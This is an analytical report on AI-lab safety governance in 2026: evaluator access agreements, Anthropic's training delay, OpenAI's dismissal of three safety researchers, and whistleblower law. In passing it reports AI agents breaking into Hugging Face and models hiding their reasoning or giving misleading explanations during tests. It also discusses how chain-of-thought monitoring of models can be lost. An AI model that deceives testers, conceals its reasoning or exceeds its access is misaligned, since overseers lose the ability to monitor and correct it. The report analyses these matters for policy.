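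OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to give evaluators more access over time. Evaluators can already ask to meet staff who are not on the approved list. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, whereas the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. OpenAI cannot remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may disclose that the company refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing good evaluators, but says the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge.

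Different pressures seem to have produced the pledge and the contracts. Altman made the pledge just after his main competitor had made the same one, when refusing would have looked bad to the public and to his own staff. In November, OpenAI did not mention the pledge. It said the contracts supported its commitments under the White House accord it had signed in September, which asked only for independent assessments of its safety controls. California also sued OpenAI that week over what it called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had presumably started negotiating with the evaluators before then, so the lawsuit probably did not cause the contracts. But a company that expects lawsuits has reason both to invite evaluators in and to control what they write down.

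### The November warnings and Anthropic's delay

On 24 November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen sources, some of whom described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations during tests. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that leaders would put profits first. Mint adds that executives as well as researchers disagreed about whether to continue, which would mean the dispute was not simply between staff and management.

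OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The latter point matters because a company can satisfy the public by not selling a dangerous model while its own researchers keep using it. The July incident involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

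Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company wanted to improve the model's behaviour and better protect its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft.

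Amodei also said that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI from improving itself without people understanding it.

Amodei denied that any actual or suspected incident had caused the delay. The Axios article probably didn't cause it either, because training was due to begin in November and Anthropic must have postponed it before or around the time the article appeared. The staff Axios interviewed had presumably been making the same arguments inside the company for some time and could have influenced the decision, but Amodei did not mention them. Four weeks after an election that gave Democrats control of Congress, he presented the delay and the waiting period as first steps towards following the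 law he was proposing. Lawmakers are more likely to believe that companies can operate under such rules if one company is already following them.

The timing also suited Anthropic commercially. It had sold shares for $81 billion on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record, and announced the delay 11 days later. Amodei said only that the company had "recently" made the decision, so it is unclear whether it came before the sale. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They had fallen below their offer price the week before, and one day's movement can have many causes, but buyers evidently did not think a six-week delay would do the company much harm.

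### How much the pledges cost

Some of Anthropic's critics agree with the investors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how long each measure would delay dangerous AI. The median estimate for the six-week postponement was two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic has postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods, and the model they start training in January will benefit from them.

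The waiting period has a larger effect in Lifland's model because it slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. If Anthropic kept to 14 days for every new model, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These numbers depend on assumptions about a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland gives them wide ranges. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates, and by that comparison Anthropic's most publicised concession would delay automation the least.

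Lifland also thinks a safe outcome would require many years of slower progress and an agreement with China. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide.

Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that falls behind may lose customers for good, so a delay could be expensive for Anthropic even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also pointed to launches Anthropic had paused. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work,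 which probably costs it more than the delay does. Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he says would be "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

He also argues that small steps spread to other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Recruits can apply this pressure before they join because staff are scarce. Altman's matching pledge in September is some evidence that competitors copy one another, but the narrower agreements in November suggest that they copy the announcement more readily than the terms. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

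In February, Anthropic stopped promising to delay a model if its safeguards fell short. In November it did roughly that, delaying a model until its safeguards improved, and it acted alone while its competitors were still racing. The old policy required a pause if Anthropic fell short of safeguards it had published in advance. This time, its executives will use their own judgment in January to decide whether alignment and security are good enough for training to begin. Amodei says they will wait longer if they are not satisfied.

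## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. If public alarm protects insiders, these three should have been hard to dismiss. Polls found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and less than three weeks earlier Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the incident behind much of the alarm, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

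### What the three had argued for

Since late 2024, many advanced models have written out their reasoning on an internal scratchpad, called a chain of thought, before answering. People who read the scratchpad can sometimes see a model planning to break a rule. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve people's ability to monitor models this way. Wang and researchers from several large developers were among the co-authors. OpenAI's staff later used the scratchpads to work out what the company's agents had done to Hugging Face.

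A company can lose this ability by designing models that do more of their thinking without writing it down. Such models may be more capable, so each developer has a reason to build them even if all would prefer that nobody did. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes how Balesni tried to prevent this. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

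Korbak studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. He was also the company's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the July incident, and complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Korbak and colleagues also credit her with coining "pacing", the term the July staff petition made popular.

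OpenAI's leaders agreed with much of this. Pachocki had said publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The disagreement was more about how freely employees could work with outsiders to protect it.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also warned about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak.

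Security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

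Balesni was an obvious suspect because he had spent August arguing against designs that hide a model's reasoning, and a news site then published a story about that problem. Insiders risk this suspicion whenever the press takes up their cause, whether or not they spoke to a reporter.

The three researchers say they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, since companies are less likely to discuss their designs with each other after a leak. But the article also prompted Pachocki to repeat the researchers' main worry in public, so an investigator could reasonably have thought it helped them.

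### The two accounts

On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI said in a statement the next day that the inquiry had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The Indian Express, 2026).

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" | Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the reason |
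| Leaking | They mishandled sensitive information | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Contact with METR | It did not link the dismissals to METR | Managers told Korbak that the reason was how he had communicated with METR |
| Signal | Staff were not approved to use it, but this was not the only reason | OpenAI cited the disappearing messages, which are a common security precaution |
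| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Managers told Wang she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing the email |
| The rules | Clear | Still being written during the July investigation |
| Explanation | It generally keeps employment matters private | They received nothing in writing |

OpenAI also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe any of the violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

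Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked the IT department to do so, nearly a year before her dismissal. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI says it had no objection to the access itself, which leaves unclear what it did object to. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours that someone shared a memo written for the board, but say the company never asked them about it.

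Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that he and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the July incident, so he was not simply an outsider. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sending it.

Outsiders can't check what the messages contained, and some of them no longer exist, so neither side can use those to show whether there was a leak. OpenAI also has not published the policies it says the three broke. The most useful evidence would be how it treated other employees who used Signal with outside researchers. If they kept their jobs, the rule was probably a pretext.

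Some of OpenAI's other conduct supports its claim that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Three days before news of the dismissals broke, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model. Joshua Achiam kept his job after criticising the company's subpoenas in 2025. But the researchers worried about Astra took their concerns to executives, and the subpoenas Achiam criticised were already public. Korbak and Balesni wanted outsiders to know more about OpenAI's models, which threatened something the company considers commercially valuable.

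Both explanations can be partly true. An employee who raises uncomfortable concerns can also break a rule, and a manager who is tired of the concerns may be less forgiving when that happens. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it presumably thought the three researchers had done something worse, and it should be able to tell them what it thinks they did.

### What happened afterwards

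Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured how many feel this way. Still, the fear would be reasonable, because employees know that three people lost their jobs after dealing with outside researchers, but not which messages or documents caused it. The safest course for them is to avoid outside researchers.

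This kind of silence would hurt evaluators even if OpenAI gave them plenty of data. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale as saying that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI may have good security reasons for requiring Apollo Research to report approaches from unapproved employees, but after the October dismissals that rule will discourage more people.

Some staff at AI companies still voiced concerns after the dismissals. Seven weeks after the letter, Axios quoted employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. They spoke anonymously, whereas several researchers had backed Jacob Coxon under their own names in September. Some of those interviewed worked at Anthropic, so the article is limited evidence of how OpenAI's staff responded.

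In its reply to the letter, OpenAI agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This was easy to say because it commits the company to nothing until its competitors act. OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators, and it signed them five weeks later. Criticism of the dismissals may have made it harder for OpenAI to abandon the contracts, but it can't be why the company started negotiating them, because Altman had already promised access in September.

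The criticism does not seem to have improved the terms much either. During the week he was dismissed, Balesni saw evaluators negotiating over small increases in access. Given Altman's promise, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, all three researchers consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge.

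On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

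The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, OpenAI let the employees speak but did not act on their warning. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the episode out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

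OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, but the lawmakers could not force it to. Congressman Greg Casar had already complained publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic were unwilling to give Congress information it requested about cybersecurity incidents. Democrats will control House committees from January and can then issue subpoenas. The three researchers can then testify about what happened even if OpenAI does not answer the lawmakers' letters, which is probably the most valuable thing public attention has brought them.

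California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of answering subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information" and heavily limited records. These are only allegations, but an investigator who can't get documents from a company needs employees who are willing to talk, and California law protects some of them.

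### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Two months later, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the company had reprimanded him for sharing the memo with board members.

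According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He thought he had removed everything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

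His case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men had taken their concerns to board members, and both say they shared a document with outside researchers only after removing company secrets. In each case OpenAI said the concerns were not the reason for the dismissal. The main difference is that the 2026 dismissals drew far more public attention. That attention brought the researchers a detailed reply from the company and support in Congress, but it did not get their jobs back. Two cases can't show that attention never protects anyone, especially as nobody outside OpenAI knows about any employees it considered dismissing but kept.

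In a third case, in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that it is almost impossible to prove that a dismissal like hers was retaliation. They think the remaining staff learn from this that speaking up is dangerous. Staff would learn the same lesson even if OpenAI's explanation were true, because they can't check it.

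### What the law protects

Building a model whose reasoning nobody can read is not illegal, so ordinary whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who warns about one, a gap that "A Right to Warn" described in 2024. California has partly closed that gap with SB 53, and the European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. Congress has a broader bill but has not passed it.

| What the employee does | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill (not yet law) |
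|---|---|---|---|
| Warns a manager or an authority | Protected if the employee works on critical safety risks and the warning concerns a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Protected if the warning concerns a breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Protected if the warning concerns a breach of federal AI law, a security lapse or a failure to respond to a specific danger |
| Talks to an evaluator such as METR | Not protected | Usually not protected | Not protected |
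| Gives model designs to an authority | Probably protected if the designs are evidence of such a danger or breach | Protected if necessary to reveal a breach | Probably protected if the disclosure is otherwise lawful |
| Gives model designs to an evaluator or reporter | Not protected | Protected only in narrow circumstances | Not protected |

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial" danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must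 also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, which meets part of what "A Right to Warn" requested.

All three researchers probably had jobs that SB 53 covers, and they had raised concerns inside OpenAI. It would be harder to show that those concerns were specific enough. A warning that one model was hiding its plans during tests would have a good chance of qualifying. A general argument that companies should avoid certain designs might not qualify, because it describes the loss of a safeguard rather than a particular danger.

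If the researchers met that requirement, they would need to show only that their warnings contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Its rules on Signal and sensitive information would be central to that defence, and it would have to give the court an explanation it has declined to give publicly.

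SB 53 doesn't cover conversations with METR, because METR's staff are neither a public authority nor OpenAI employees, whatever access Altman promised them. Under SB 53, OpenAI could invite an evaluator in, appoint a researcher to work with it, and then dismiss that researcher for what he told it, provided this was the real reason for the dismissal. Legislators could change this by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients, on condition that the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential.

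The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets workers report breaches of EU law inside their organisation or to an authority. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of its own rules, which require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Workers may also go public if a report produces no adequate action, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. They may lawfully reveal a trade secret when this is necessary to expose the breach. An employer who punishes someone after a protected report must prove that the report was not the reason.

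This protects workers more than California law does, especially if they go to the press. But the worker must be reporting a breach, and an employee in San Francisco probably could not rely on rules that European countries enforce through their own courts. Telling METR about a risk would not ordinarily count as a report to an authority, though a company could appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel.

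A bipartisan group of six US senators led by Republican Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The group included Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, who later opposed the ban on state AI laws. The bill would protect contractors and current and former employees. It covers a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Employees would have to prove only that they had acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

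The bill text from U.S. Congress lists regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement agencies and members or committees of Congress as outside recipients of reports. Congress Docket's summary of the House version also includes reports made inside the company. Neither lists private evaluators. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so companies could argue that it does not protect an employee who revealed model designs in breach of a confidentiality agreement. That argument would be weaker if the employee had given the designs to a congressional committee rather than to a friend at another laboratory.

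There is a good case for protecting model designs more tightly than warnings. A competitor or a foreign government could use a leaked design to build a more dangerous model, and even Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model architecture. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without waiting for a legislature to act. They did not ask for a right to publish designs.

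Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, a procedure that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take office in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Those supporters include the House Republican Jay Obernolte and three Democratic senators who will then be in the majority.
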